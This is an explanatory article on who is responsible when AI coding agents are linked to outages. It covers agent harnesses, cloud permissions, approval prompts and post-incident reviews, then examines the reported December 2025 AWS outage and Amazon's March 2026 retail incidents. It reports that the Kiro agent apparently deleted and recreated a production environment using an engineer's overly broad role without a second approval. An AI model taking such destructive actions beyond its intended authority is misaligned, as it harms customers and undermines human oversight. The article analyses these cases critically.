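# Who is responsible when an AI coding agent is linked to a cloud outage

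## Coding agents, permissions and how outages are reviewed

A coding agent is an AI system that writes computer code and also runs commands or changes systems by itself to complete a task. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that one such agent, Amazon's Kiro, had caused a 13-hour outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing business. Amazon replied that an engineer's misconfigured access, not AI, was the cause. Such disputes involve at least three human parties: the operator, who sets the agent to work and whose access it uses; the operator's employer; and the toolmaker, which builds and supplies the agent. Judging who is responsible requires some knowledge of how an agent gets access to a system, who checks its actions, and what a company records when something breaks.

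### From a task to a command

A coding agent consists of a language model, which can only take in and produce text, and an ordinary program around it, often called a harness, which carries out commands on a computer. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two work together in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

The operator types a task. The harness adds standing instructions and a list of available tools, then sends all of this to the model. The tools include a shell, which can run almost any command on the machine. The model's reply is either a closing message to the operator or a request to run a tool. If it is a request, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the text and sends the longer text back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a closing message. A single task can lead to hundreds of commands.

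Suppose an operator writes, "Customers say the order page is slow. Fix it." The model first plans to read the logs, find the slow part, change it and test. Its first command opens a log, which points to an overloaded database. The second command lists the database's settings and the third changes one of them, although the operator never mentioned a database. Each command depends on the output of the one before, so neither the operator nor the toolmaker could have listed the commands in advance. AWS likewise notes in its guidance on agent access that an engineer can read a conventional program's source code and identify every call it will make, whereas an agent's code shows only which tools are available.

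Some limits on an agent are only written instructions, which a model can fail to follow. Codex, for example, sends the model a message stating which folders it can write to and when it should ask the operator first. Other limits are technical, such as a sandbox, which stops commands from reaching anything outside a closed-off area. The Codex sandbox covers only the shell tool that comes with Codex, as Bolin notes; tools that the operator connects from elsewhere need their own guardrails.

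### Accounts, roles and permissions

A cloud provider rents out computers, storage and databases over the internet. What a customer rents sits in an account, and everything anyone does there is a request, such as to read a file, change a setting or delete a database. The provider handles each request in two steps. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and other Google engineers, distinguishes authentication, which verifies who is asking, from authorization, which determines whether that party may do what it asks.

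At AWS, requests often come from a role. AWS's *IAM roles* defines a role as an identity with specific permissions that, unlike a personal login, anyone who needs it can take on. Permissions are the actions that the system will technically let an account or role carry out. Written policies set these permissions, and AWS's *IAM Identities* explains that a policy covers which actions can be carried out, on which resources and under what conditions.

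In an invented example, an online shop has a role called shop-maintainer, which permits reading, changing and deleting any database in the shop's account. Maria, an engineer, uses it every day to read and change things, and about once a year to delete a database that the shop no longer needs. The shop also keeps test copies of its databases, which look much like the ones in production, the live systems that customers use. The role permits deleting either kind, and the live order database has been safe so far because Maria knows which one it is. Barrett and colleagues recommend a separate test environment with its own credentials (the digital keys that prove an identity), so that a mistake in a test cannot reach production, but the shop has not yet set one up.

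Maria starts a coding agent on her laptop. The agent needs credentials to send requests to AWS, and it uses hers, which are already on the machine. This is the usual arrangement. According to AWS, assistants such as Kiro and Anthropic's Claude Code work with credentials from the developer's local environment, and without further controls developers often let them use administrator credentials, shared roles or even production roles. If the agent sends a request to delete the order database, AWS checks whether shop-maintainer may delete databases. Because it may, AWS deletes the database, just as it would if Maria had typed the command. Her permissions were wider than the agent's authority, meaning what anyone had told or entitled it to do.

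AWS offers a way to tell the two apart. When an agent works through certain connecting servers that AWS manages, those servers mark each request, and a customer can write a policy that blocks marked deletion requests. An agent that runs commands directly in a shell bypasses these servers, so its requests are not marked.

The danger does not depend on AI. Barrett and colleagues discuss a simple script that only needs to copy a settings file to a company's web servers. If the script logs in with the full permissions of the account that runs those servers, it can also shut them down permanently, and a bug could take them all down at once. They recommend least privilege, which means giving each person, program and machine only the access its task requires. This minimum is harder to work out for a coding agent, because nobody knows beforehand which commands the task will take. AWS therefore tells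 customers to assume that an agent could use any permission it holds, and to consider how much damage that would cause.

Nothing technical forces an agent to share its operator's role. Agents that run on a company's servers, and not on a laptop, normally have a role of their own, and AWS advises elsewhere that an agent's identity should never inherit the permissions of human identities. A security team can also attach a ceiling to a role, which AWS calls a permission boundary. The role can then carry out only those actions that appear both in its own policies and in the boundary:

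{read, change, delete} ∩ {read, change} = {read, change}

With that boundary on shop-maintainer, the agent could not have deleted anything, whatever the model produced. Maria could not have deleted anything with the role either, and AWS finds boundaries most effective on roles created only for agents. So what an agent on an engineer's laptop can do depends partly on the engineer's choices and partly on who wrote the role's policies and whether anyone set a boundary on the role.

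### Approval prompts and peer review

A model's output commonly goes through two human checks before it changes a live system. The first is the approval prompt, the agent's request for a human to allow a specific action before the harness carries it out. Anthropic documents a typical prompt from Claude Code, which shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command, and four answers: yes; yes, and stop asking about commands of this kind; yes, and switch to a mode in which an automatic classifier reviews actions instead of the operator; and no.

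Two of those four answers reduce the number of later prompts, and other agents have similar options. Kiro's *Privacy and security*, in a version of August 2026, states that Kiro asks before it runs any command unless the operator has put the command on a trusted list, and that a single asterisk on the list trusts everything. It also describes the matching as crude, since Kiro compares only the beginning of a command with the list. An operator who trusts every command that starts with "npm test" therefore also trusts a line that starts that way and then does something else. Kiro's *Permissions* describes a newer system that splits such a line and checks each part. It also describes a mode called "Approve for me", in which a model approves the actions it judges safe and asks the operator only about the doubtful ones. Knowing that an agent "asks for approval" is therefore of little use without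 knowing the version, the settings and what the operator had already approved. Neither page is evidence of how Kiro worked in December 2025.

Kiro also has a supervised mode, in which the operator reviews the agent's file changes after each round of work and can reject them. Rejecting the changes restores the files but not a cloud database that a command has deleted, which is why commands go through a separate prompt.

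The second check is peer review, in which a second person examines a change before it takes effect. AWS's *[DL.CR.2] Perform peer review for code changes* recommends that at least one other person approve every change before it joins the main body of code, after which an automated pipeline, not the author, installs it. InfoQ's *Clare Liguori on Automating Safe and “Hands-Off” Deployments at AWS*, a podcast with an AWS engineer, lists among its takeaways that every production change at Amazon passes code review.

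The operator who answers an approval prompt chose the task, wants it finished and may already have answered dozens of prompts that afternoon. A peer reviewer has no stake in finishing quickly and may notice what the operator has stopped seeing. However, an approval prompt covers a single command about to run, while code review covers written changes before they enter the main body of code. A command that an agent sends straight to a production database therefore never goes through code review. To cover such commands, a company needs a further rule under which the system blocks a risky action, or all access to production, until a second person agrees. Barrett and colleagues, who call this multi-party authorization, warn that an engineer may find it hard to refuse a manager or a senior colleague, and that the arrangement has little value unless the second person can really say no.

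AWS's *Balancing speed and safety* recommends controls for coding agents, including human approval for most code changes and again before anything reaches production. It also advises against sending everything to a human, because reviewers who see too many requests start to approve them by reflex.

### What a post-incident review contains

An outage is a period in which a service that customers rely on stops working or works too badly to be useful. It can affect one service in one region while the rest of the provider's systems keep running. Afterwards, the company that runs the service often writes a post-incident review explaining what failed, why, and what the company will change. Google's *Postmortem Culture* uses the older word "postmortem" for this review, and Amazon calls its own a Correction of Error (COE).

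AWS's *Why you should develop a correction of error (COE)* lists the parts of a COE review. The review starts with a summary that could go to the chief executive as an email. It then describes the impact, using numbers where possible to show how many customers were affected, how badly, and at what cost. The timeline has to start with the first trigger, such as a faulty release, not when the team noticed the problem, and the writers must explain any gap of more than 10 to 15 minutes. The review then includes the measurements that showed the problem, and questions about how the team detected, diagnosed and repaired it. It ends with a list of actions, each with a priority, a deadline and a person responsible.

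Amazon looks for causes with a method called the five whys. In AWS's example, an action caused a problem, the action contained a typing error, nothing validated what the engineer typed, the process did not require validation, and the tool had no validation feature. Each answer gets its own remedy. AWS adds that reviewers should never stop at "human error", since it may point to a missing safeguard, and should ask why the error was possible. In a review of Maria's outage, "the engineer ran the agent with too broad a role" would be one of the middle answers, and reviewers would then have to explain why the shop allowed it.

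A chain of whys gives one answer to each question, but outages often have several causes. AWS's *OPS11-BP02 Perform post-incident analysis* describes contributing factors as the components, conditions, actions and events that together produced an incident. For the shop, these would include the agent's delete command, the breadth of the role and the lack of a second approval. If any one of them had been different, the database might not have been lost.

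AWS states that a COE is not a process for assigning blame or punishing employees. Its reason is that the person who knows the most about an event often has the most to lose from it, and will say more if it is safe to do so. AWS's *Performing a post-incident analysis in Incident Manager* adds that an analysis does not call people out by name. This is sensible engineering, but it means that even a complete and candid review would not settle whether an engineer had been careless. Outsiders may not see the complete review, since the company writes it about itself and AWS's guidance is to communicate causes "as appropriate" and fit the message to the audience.

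### Cause, blame and payment

In public arguments about outages, people tend to confuse three questions: who or what caused the outage, who deserves blame for it, and who has to pay. Causal responsibility means being one of the causes of an outcome, whether or not anyone was at fault. Blameworthiness means deserving criticism for the outcome, given what one knew and could have done. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty for it.

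The person who caused the damage, the person who deserves blame and the person who must pay can be three different people. Suppose a waiter slips on a wet restaurant floor and spills soup on a customer's coat. The waiter caused the damage, along with the water and the leaking dishwasher it came from, but it would be unfair to criticise him because he was walking carefully and could not have seen the puddle. The manager deserves the blame, though she was nowhere near the table, because she had known about the leak for a week and kept putting off the repair. If local law makes owners pay for damage that staff do in the course of their work, the owner must pay for a new coat, although he was abroad and had never heard of the dishwasher.

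Confusion starts when someone takes an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another. "The waiter spilled the soup" describes what happened without blaming the waiter. Having been out of the room doesn't excuse the manager, and the owner can pay without admitting fault.

The same holds when the apparent culprit is software. That an agent deleted the shop's database is a claim about cause. Whether Maria was at fault depends on what she knew about the role and whether she had a narrower one to use. Statutes and contracts determine who bears the shop's losses, and they can make a party pay even if it did nothing wrong. The phrase "user error" can mislead because it names a cause and also suggests fault, and evidence of the cause isn't by itself evidence of fault.

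## The December 2025 AWS outage and Amazon's denial

On 20 February 2026, Amazon blamed "user error" for an AWS Cost Explorer failure two months earlier. AWS customers use Cost Explorer to check their usage and costs. The Financial Times had just linked the failure to Kiro, citing people familiar with the matter. Amazon and those people agree that an outage occurred, that an AI tool played some part in it, and that an engineer had wider access than expected. They disagree about whether to call the tool or the access the cause, and about whether AWS had a second, similar outage.

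### The account given to the Financial Times

Four people told the newspaper that AWS engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes in mid-December 2025. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which summarises the newspaper's report. A 13-hour interruption followed.

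An environment is the set of servers, databases and settings on which one copy of an application runs. Engineers often delete and rebuild a test environment because that can be quicker than finding out what is wrong with it. Doing the same to a production environment can leave customers without a service until the rebuilt one works. So, on the four sources' account, the agent could have caused the outage by taking a step in production that is routine in testing.

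The newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the operator's permissions, the same arrangement as on Maria's laptop. It said the engineers did not need a second person's approval for their changes, which AWS would normally require. A senior AWS employee said that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", and described the outages as "small but entirely foreseeable".

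The four sources are all anonymous. The Stack, a technology news site, calls them Amazon employees, while other outlets say only that they were familiar with the matter. Nobody outside the newspaper knows whether any of them was present, or whether all four had read the same internal document, which would effectively make them one source. Some may have had a grievance. Jacobs, in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*, mentions scepticism among staff at a time when Amazon reportedly wanted 80 percent of its developers to use AI coding tools every week. However, Amazon has since confirmed what the sources said about the month, the kind of service, the presence of AI tools and the engineer's excessive access. They were therefore probably well informed, though this does not prove that the deletion happened.

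Sources differ on the date of the Financial Times report. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* puts it late on 19 February 2026, and Amazon's reply of Friday 20 February refers to the newspaper's reporting "yesterday". The 20 February date seems to come from Reuters, since an early version of its story in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, has the Financial Times reporting "on Friday". Time zones would account for the difference, because late evening on 19 February in the United States is already the morning of 20 February in London and Hong Kong.

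### What Amazon replied

The original Financial Times story included Amazon's main defence. Amazon repeated it on the Friday afternoon in a public post, "Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI". GeekWire, a technology news site, called the rebuttal unusually pointed and noted that a story about outages caused by AI was particularly unwelcome because Amazon also sells AI coding tools to its customers.

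In the post, Amazon attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that only Cost Explorer had failed, in one of its 39 geographic regions, and that computing, storage, databases and AI services had kept running. It also said it had received no customer inquiries about the interruption.

The post does not give the region's location. Palyekar, Sultan and Ghosh reported a spokesperson's emailed statement to Reuters that placed it in mainland China, where AWS has two regions. Corey Quinn, a consultant on AWS costs, thinks even this understates the failure. In *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, Quinn (2026) writes that Cost Explorer went down for the entire China "partition", AWS's word for a group of regions it runs separately from the others. Both descriptions could be correct if AWS serves all its mainland Chinese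 customers' cost data from one region, but Quinn cites no evidence and Amazon has not addressed the point.

Amazon is right that the event was small. Customers who could not open Cost Explorer could not look up their spending there, but their own websites would have stayed up. In October 2025, a 15-hour AWS outage had disrupted Alexa, Snapchat, Fortnite and Venmo, and Amazon attributed it to a bug in its automation software, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Headlines about an "AWS outage" could suggest something on that scale. But the size of the December event has no bearing on its cause, and the lack of inquiries is consistent with 13 hours of downtime because many customers may not open Cost Explorer every day.

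Amazon's explanation of the access problem does not make clear who made the mistake. A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer "was using a role with broader permissions than expected", and that this was "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". Amazon did not say who had expected narrower permissions. An administrator may have given the role too many permissions, and the engineer might not have known. Or the engineer may have used a powerful role for a job that needed a more limited one. Amazon described the same event as both a "misconfigured role", which suggests the administrator's mistake, and "user error", which suggests the engineer's.

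AWS also told CRN that users configure which actions Kiro can take and that by default it requests authorization before taking any, according to *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. CRN concluded that the AI "did not bypass human engineers", but a default setting is not enough to show that. The engineer may have seen a prompt for the deletion and accepted it, or may have trusted a whole class of commands earlier, so that no prompt appeared. The senior employee's phrase "without intervention" fits the second possibility better, but it is imprecise and describes two incidents.

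Finally, a spokesperson acknowledged that AI tools were involved but called this "a coincidence", arguing that any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same issue.

### The safeguards

Amazon said it introduced numerous safeguards after the outage, but its post names only one, "mandatory peer review for production access". The Decoder and Jacobs also mention staff training, which Jacobs describes as training in the use of AI tools.

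It is hard to tell how much difference the peer review made. The Stack pointed out that Amazon had not said who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access to production. Quinn describes it as a review of AI-generated changes, but Amazon's wording does not limit it to those. In a post on 11 March 2026, mainly about incidents on its retail site, Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. If that denial covers AWS as well, the December rule must apply to anyone who wants access to production, with or without an agent. That would fit Amazon's diagnosis of an access problem. An engineer who starts an agent with production access would then need a colleague to approve that access, but not necessarily each command the agent runs.

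The Financial Times reported that a second person's approval was normally required already, so the new rule may have closed an exception rather than created a new check. Amazon has not described the rule that applied before December.

The safeguards suggest that Amazon found something to correct in its own arrangements, as its guidance on Corrections of Error would lead one to expect. The Decoder says their timing "sits uneasily" with the claim of mere user error, but that goes a little too far. Peer review guards against human mistakes as well as an agent's, so a company that blamed only its engineer could still have adopted it.

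### The alleged second outage

The newspaper also reported an earlier outage of a different system. According to Jacobs, three employees said that Amazon Q Developer, an AI assistant that helps engineers write code, had played a part in it. As with Kiro, the engineers reportedly needed no second approval. No published account names the system, describes what Q Developer did or gives the length of the outage. The month is also uncertain, since Palyekar and colleagues put both outages in December, while most other outlets refer to "recent months".

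Amazon's account of the second incident changed within a day. It first told the Financial Times that the incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* likewise reports that Amazon attributed the "incidents", in the plural, to "user error, not AI error". In its post, the company then called the claim that a second event had impacted AWS "entirely false". After GeekWire published its article on the post, an AWS spokesperson told the site that the second event had happened in a part of Amazon outside the AWS business.

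Amazon's explanation of the second event and its denial can both be true if an engineer in another part of Amazon made an error and the effects stayed outside AWS. In that case, Amazon denied only that the event affected AWS. But its post did nothing to prevent readers from taking "entirely false" to mean that there had been no second event, and anyone who read it that way would have been misled.

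The first spokesperson's wording is still awkward for Amazon. Someone who knew that the event was outside AWS would have had little reason to specify that it did not affect a "customer facing" AWS service. Those words make more sense if the event affected an internal AWS system, one that staff use and customers never see. Perhaps the spokesperson was being careful before the facts were clear, or perhaps people at Amazon disagree about which internal systems belong to AWS. AWS also told The Decoder that the safeguards came "following these events", although the rest of its statement describes only one event. The plural is only weak evidence against Amazon's denial.

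The employees' account is no firmer. The senior AWS employee said, "We've already seen at least two production outages", and "we" could mean AWS or the whole of Amazon. A second incident probably occurred somewhere in the company, but the claim that it involved Q Developer rests on three anonymous employees, and which part of the company it occurred in is disputed.

### How much of the account Amazon contradicts

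Claim by claim, the two sides stand as follows.

| Claim | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Cost Explorer failed in one mainland China region in December 2025 | Agreed | Palyekar and colleagues; The Decoder |
| The interruption lasted 13 hours | Reported, not denied; Amazon says "brief" | The Decoder; Amazon |
| AI tools played some part | Agreed; Amazon says by "coincidence" | Engadget |
| Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment | Reported, neither confirmed nor denied | TechTarget |
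| The engineer's role had broader permissions than expected | Stated by Amazon; fits the sources' account | The Stack |
| Kiro had the operator's permissions, and no second person had to approve | Reported, not denied | The Decoder |
| No customer inquired about the interruption | Amazon's word only | Amazon |
| The cause was user error, "not AI" | Disputed | Amazon; The Decoder |
| A second incident occurred somewhere in Amazon | Agreed | GeekWire |
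| The second incident affected AWS | Disputed | GeekWire |
| Kiro's task, the engineer's instructions and the prompts shown | Unknown | None |

Amazon presented its post as a correction but disputed almost none of the reported sequence of actions. TechTarget noted that the company had neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro deleted a production environment. If the deletion had never happened, saying so would have been the simplest correction and the most damaging to the newspaper's account. Amazon's silence is therefore evidence for that account, though weak, because companies often decline to discuss the details of internal failures whether or not the reports are true.

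Amazon's own explanation is a stronger reason to take the account seriously, because it leaves out a step. A role with too many permissions breaks nothing until someone or something uses it. In its explanation, Amazon says an engineer was using such a role and Cost Explorer then failed, but does not identify the request that caused the failure or say whether a person or an agent sent it. The four sources say Kiro deleted the environment, and Amazon has offered no alternative account of that step.

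The two accounts are therefore consistent except for the words "not AI", which can mean two things. They might mean that no AI system took the step that brought the service down, but then it is difficult to see what the "coincidence" was. Or they might mean that an AI system took that step, but that the excessive permissions, not the AI system, should count as the cause. The second reading fits Amazon's other remarks. It makes the denial a judgment about which condition matters most, and new facts about the deletion could not refute that judgment by themselves.

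The length of the interruption is a smaller example of the same pattern. Amazon called the event brief, though most people would not describe the reported thirteen hours that way. Amazon has not given its own figure, and its published statements do not show whether it was comparing the event with larger outages or disputes the number.

### Details that appear only in retellings

Some widely repeated details have no visible source in the newspaper's reporting or Amazon's statements. In a commentary on the case, the software company Docker writes that Kiro was dealing with a bug, that no confirmation prompt appeared and that the engineer never had a chance to step in. If true, these details would show that the agent went far beyond a modest task and that nobody approved the deletion. According to other outlets, the newspaper's sources said only that engineers had let Kiro make "certain changes"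 and resolve "an issue".

Quinn gives a more technical account, writing that Kiro "executed a CloudFormation teardown-and-replace". CloudFormation is an AWS service that builds cloud resources from a written template and can delete and rebuild them. It would be a natural way to delete and recreate an environment at AWS, and Quinn knows the company well. He may have heard this detail from a contact or inferred it from the quoted phrase, but he doesn't say, so it remains unconfirmed.

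Other additions look like misreadings. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* says that Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes and that the engineer had broader permissions than lower-ranking employees. But The Decoder describes the second approval as a requirement for engineers' changes rather than Kiro's, and Amazon said the engineer had broader permissions than it had expected. Gizmodo also attributes the second incident to Kiro, while The Decoder and Jacobs both name Q Developer.

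The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor of AI incidents whose summaries are partly AI-generated. Its entry *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) describes Kiro as making "unauthorized changes". The press reports do not support the word "unauthorized", because the four sources said that engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes, and the role evidently permitted them. Nobody has said publicly whether the engineers meant to allow a deletion in particular, so, in the terms of the Maria's shop example, Kiro had the permissions but it is not known whether it had the authority.

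*Incident 1442* (2026), an entry in the separate, non-OECD AI Incident Database, is more careful. It qualifies nearly every claim with "reportedly" or "allegedly" and explains that its date of 15 December 2025 is approximate because press reports give only mid-December. It lists five items: Amazon's post, a blog article and three news stories that all draw on the Financial Times. A long list of articles about the outage can therefore look like independent confirmation when most of them repeat one newspaper's sources and one company's reply.

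### What Amazon has not published

According to The Decoder, Amazon posted an internal postmortem describing an outage of AWS cost management features. Amazon's public post also cites the event as an example of the incidents its Correction of Error process covers. TechRadar reports that the company never shared the review publicly. That isn't suspicious by itself, because AWS publishes a full postmortem about once a year by The Stack's count, and a failure of one cost tool in one region would be an unlikely candidate.

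The missing review matters because the public statements leave out most of what an investigator would want to know. First, Amazon has not disclosed what the engineer asked Kiro to do. If Kiro deleted the environment when asked to correct one setting, the engineer has a complaint about the agent. That complaint is much weaker if the engineer asked Kiro to rebuild the environment, because the error may have been to point the agent at production. Amazon also has not disclosed the instructions that came with the task, such as whether the engineer told Kiro that the system was live or told it to leave some parts alone.

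The prompts are also missing. A record of the session could show whether Kiro asked before it deleted anything, what the engineer saw, and which commands the engineer had already chosen to trust. It could also show how many engineers were at work, since the newspaper's sources mention "engineers" and Amazon mentions "an engineer". Amazon has not said who configured the role, how long it had been too broad, or whether anyone had noticed.

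The recovery is also unexplained. A decision to delete an environment may explain why the outage began, but not why it lasted 13 hours. Staff may have been slow to detect the failure, the rebuild may have stalled, or a backup may have been missing. Any of these would be a contributing factor, regardless of whether Kiro or a person had sent the deletion request.

Amazon's post of 11 March disclosed nothing further about the December outage. It concerned outages on the retail site, which Amazon said had not involved AWS.

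## What counts as AI involvement in an outage

Amazon and the Financial Times' sources agreed that AI tools played some part in the December outage, but "AI was involved" can mean that an agent took down a system by itself, that a person installed code an AI system had written, or that a person followed an AI system's advice. It can also mean that AI only gave people a reason to make a change, or that someone was using an AI tool that made no difference. People have a different degree of control in each case, and establishing each one takes different evidence. The same confusion arose again in March 2026, when Amazon and the newspaper disagreed about a series of outages on Amazon's retail site.

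### Five kinds of involvement

In the invented online shop, Maria's agent carried out the damaging action because it sent the request that deleted the order database. People controlled that action mostly in advance, through the permissions they gave the role, the task they set and the commands they chose to trust. To establish that an agent acted, an investigator needs a record of its session containing the damaging command. AWS's record of the request may not be enough, because the agent used Maria's role.

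Suppose instead that the agent writes a new discount calculator, a colleague reviews it and the shop installs it. A week later it sets every price to zero and the shop has to close. This outage came from AI-written code, which people could read and test before it took effect. That gave them more control than they would have had over a command that ran within seconds, though less if the colleague had forty such changes to review that day. The evidence would have to show that AI wrote the faulty lines, not just something else in the same release.

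In another version, Maria asks an AI assistant how many connections the order database can handle. The assistant answers 5,000, she enters that number and the database fails. Maria took the last step and could have refused, but her control depended on being able to check the answer. A saved conversation would show what the assistant told her, but an investigator would also need some reason to think she relied on it and had not already settled on 5,000.

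AI may also only prompt a change, as when an AI system finds a security flaw and engineers write and install a faulty patch themselves. AI influenced what they worked on, and perhaps how much they hurried, but they controlled the patch. A dated flaw report that links to the patch would establish this kind of involvement, but it would not show that AI had any part in the fault.

Finally, an AI tool may be present without making a difference. If Maria mistypes a setting by hand while an assistant summarises her email, nobody would call the resulting outage AI-related. In real outages, it is harder to prove that AI made no difference, because the tool usually did something relevant. Amazon's point that any developer tool could have led to the Kiro outage only means that an engineer could have caused it without AI. To show that AI made no difference, Amazon would need evidence that the engineer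 would have caused the outage anyway, for example by typing the same deletion by hand.

Some cases fit more than one category. For example, an engineer may paste a command suggested by an AI assistant into a terminal unchanged. Whether this is AI advice or AI-written code depends on whether "code" includes commands and settings, and companies can use the word either way.

### The retail outages of March 2026

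Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week, according to a Financial Times count cited in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). The best-known one, on Thursday 5 March, lasted about six hours and kept shoppers from checking out, seeing prices or opening their accounts. More than 22,000 users reported problems to Downdetector, a site that tracks outages, and Amazon attributed the failure at the time to "a software code deployment", according to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026).

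The Indian Express' *Amazon looks to add stricter checks after outages* summarises reports on two of the outages, based on Amazon's internal documents. On 2 March, shoppers saw incorrect delivery times, and Amazon lost about 120,000 orders. In an internal review, Amazon reportedly named the Q coding assistant as a primary contributor. On 5 March, US orders fell by 99 percent and Amazon lost 6.3 million orders. A key factor was a production change that someone had deployed without approval. The article dates the six-hour failure to 2 March, but Roytburg's date of 5 March is more plausible, because shoppers being unable to check out would explain a near-total loss of orders better than incorrect delivery times would.

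On Tuesday 10 March, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the retail site's infrastructure, used a regular weekly meeting to discuss the outages. Attendance was normally optional, but Techzine's *Amazon calls engineers together after AI-related outages* reports that it was mandatory this time. A briefing note for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" since the third quarter of 2025 with a "high blast radius", meaning that each failure affected many other things. The note linked the trend to factors including "Gen-AI assisted changes" and "novel GenAI usage for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established".

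The Financial Times, which viewed both versions according to Roytburg, reported that someone deleted the reference to "GenAI-assisted changes" before the meeting. The HR Digest's *In the faltering era of AI, Amazon conducts a deep dive* attributes a similar report of an older version to CNBC. These accounts don't make clear whether the line about novel usage survived. The deletion looks bad for a company that sells AI coding tools, but an editor might also have removed the phrase because it was wrong. The earlier draft is therefore better evidence than the deletion. Its writer was addressing Amazon's own engineers and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the role of AI, though a draft may contain unchecked claims.

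### Amazon's second correction

Amazon replied on 11 March that the meeting had reviewed a few unrelated outages from a single week. Only one had involved AI tools "in any way", and none had involved AI-written code. In the one incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said that the cause "was unrelated to AI" and that its systems had let an engineering team's error do more damage than it should have. It had since addressed the issue and updated its internal guidance. Amazon also denied that AWS services were involved or that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.

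Amazon adds in its post that other media repeated false claims "even after the Financial Times corrected some of its initial assertions". It does not identify those assertions, and neither do Roytburg, Rogelberg or Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*, although all three report Amazon's denials. The correction might have concerned the number of incidents that involved AI, the approval rule or a detail unrelated to AI. If Amazon is right, the first version of the story contained errors, but the newspaper did not necessarily withdraw its claim about AI-assisted changes. Roytburg was still citing the newspaper for the deleted reference the day after Amazon's post.

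The published details can be matched to the kinds of involvement only in part.

| Event | Reported cause | Involvement of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March, about 120,000 lost orders | Amazon Q among the primary contributors (The Indian Express) | Advice, if this is the incident Amazon described |
| 5 March, 6.3 million lost orders | A production change without approval, among other factors (The Indian Express) | None reported for this outage in particular |
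| The other two incidents that week | Not reported | Not reported |
| The trend since the third quarter of 2025 | Several factors, including "Gen-AI assisted changes" (Techzine) | Kind not specified |

Amazon has not said which outage came from the outdated wiki. The 2 March outage is more likely, since it is the only one for which reports name a specific AI tool. If so, the far larger failure of 5 March had no known connection to AI, and presenting the two together is misleading. Roytburg's headline nevertheless attributes the website crash to an AI agent's inaccurate advice, and Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* describes the six-hour failure and the wiki incident as if they were one event.

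Amazon's reply also covers only one week of outages, while the briefing note described a trend over roughly half a year. There could have been several AI-assisted failures in the autumn besides the March incident that involved AI advice, and Amazon neither confirms nor denies in its post that there were any.

### AI-assisted, AI-written and caused by AI

The briefing note's phrase was "Gen-AI assisted changes". A change can be AI-assisted if an engineer asked a chatbot one question before making it, and it need not involve code, since engineers also change settings. "AI-written code" is a narrower claim, because an AI system must have produced the code itself. "Caused by AI" means that AI's contribution helped bring about the outage, which neither of the other descriptions establishes. For example, good AI-written code can be part of a release that fails because of something else.

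Several outlets shifted between different claims about AI's role without saying so. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* quotes the briefing's phrase about AI-assisted changes under a headline about AI-generated code. heise online's *AI coding tools caused outages at Amazon* reports that, according to internal documents, AI-generated changes "triggered the problems". The text of PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* is more careful, tying only some of the incidents to AI coding tools.

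*AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, first describes code changes "assisted by" AI, then refers to inadequate review of "AI-generated code", and treats both as the cause of the outages. It also lists AWS among the affected services, although Amazon said the March incidents were limited to its retail business.

Given these differences, Amazon and the Financial Times could both be right about much of what they said. An internal document could have linked a trend of incidents to AI-assisted changes, as the newspaper reported, even if none of the outages Amazon reviewed involved AI-written code. In its post, Amazon disputed the suggestion that AI-written code had caused several outages, so a reader could fully accept that denial and still believe that AI contributed to one of them.

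Amazon is less convincing when it says the cause of the wiki incident "was unrelated to AI". By its own account, an engineer followed inaccurate advice from an AI tool. Quinn doubts that stale documents and bad advice make much of a defence, and he is right that AI was still involved. Amazon's point about its systems explains why the error spread so far, but not why the engineer made it.

Amazon could still be right if the wiki page plainly gave the outdated instruction and the tool repeated it, because an engineer who read the page directly might well have made the same mistake. But if the tool drew a conclusion that the page did not support, the mistake began with the tool. Amazon's word "inferred" suggests the second possibility but does not confirm it. Wharton calls the error a "hallucination", the usual term for something a model makes up, which goes beyond what Amazon disclosed. The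 wiki page, the engineer's question and the tool's answer would together settle the matter, but Amazon has published none of them.

### The disputed approval rule

Many outlets reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to approve their AI-assisted changes. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon calls engineers to address issues caused by use of AI tools* and Rogelberg trace the rule to Treadwell's email, while PC Gamer traces it to the briefing note. All three quote other sentences from the email but only paraphrase the rule. Amazon told Rogelberg that no such requirement exists. Wharton still presents the extra reviews as fact, in an article that also quotes Amazon's explanation of the wiki incident.

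Amazon did tighten some controls. Canadian Occupational Safety describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers, including ordering and payments. Engineers reportedly have to document changes to these systems more fully, get additional approvals and pass automated reliability checks. The Indian Express says that two other people must review each change. As reported, the reset applies to important changes whether or not AI was involved, which would make Amazon's denial of a rule specifically about AI literally true.

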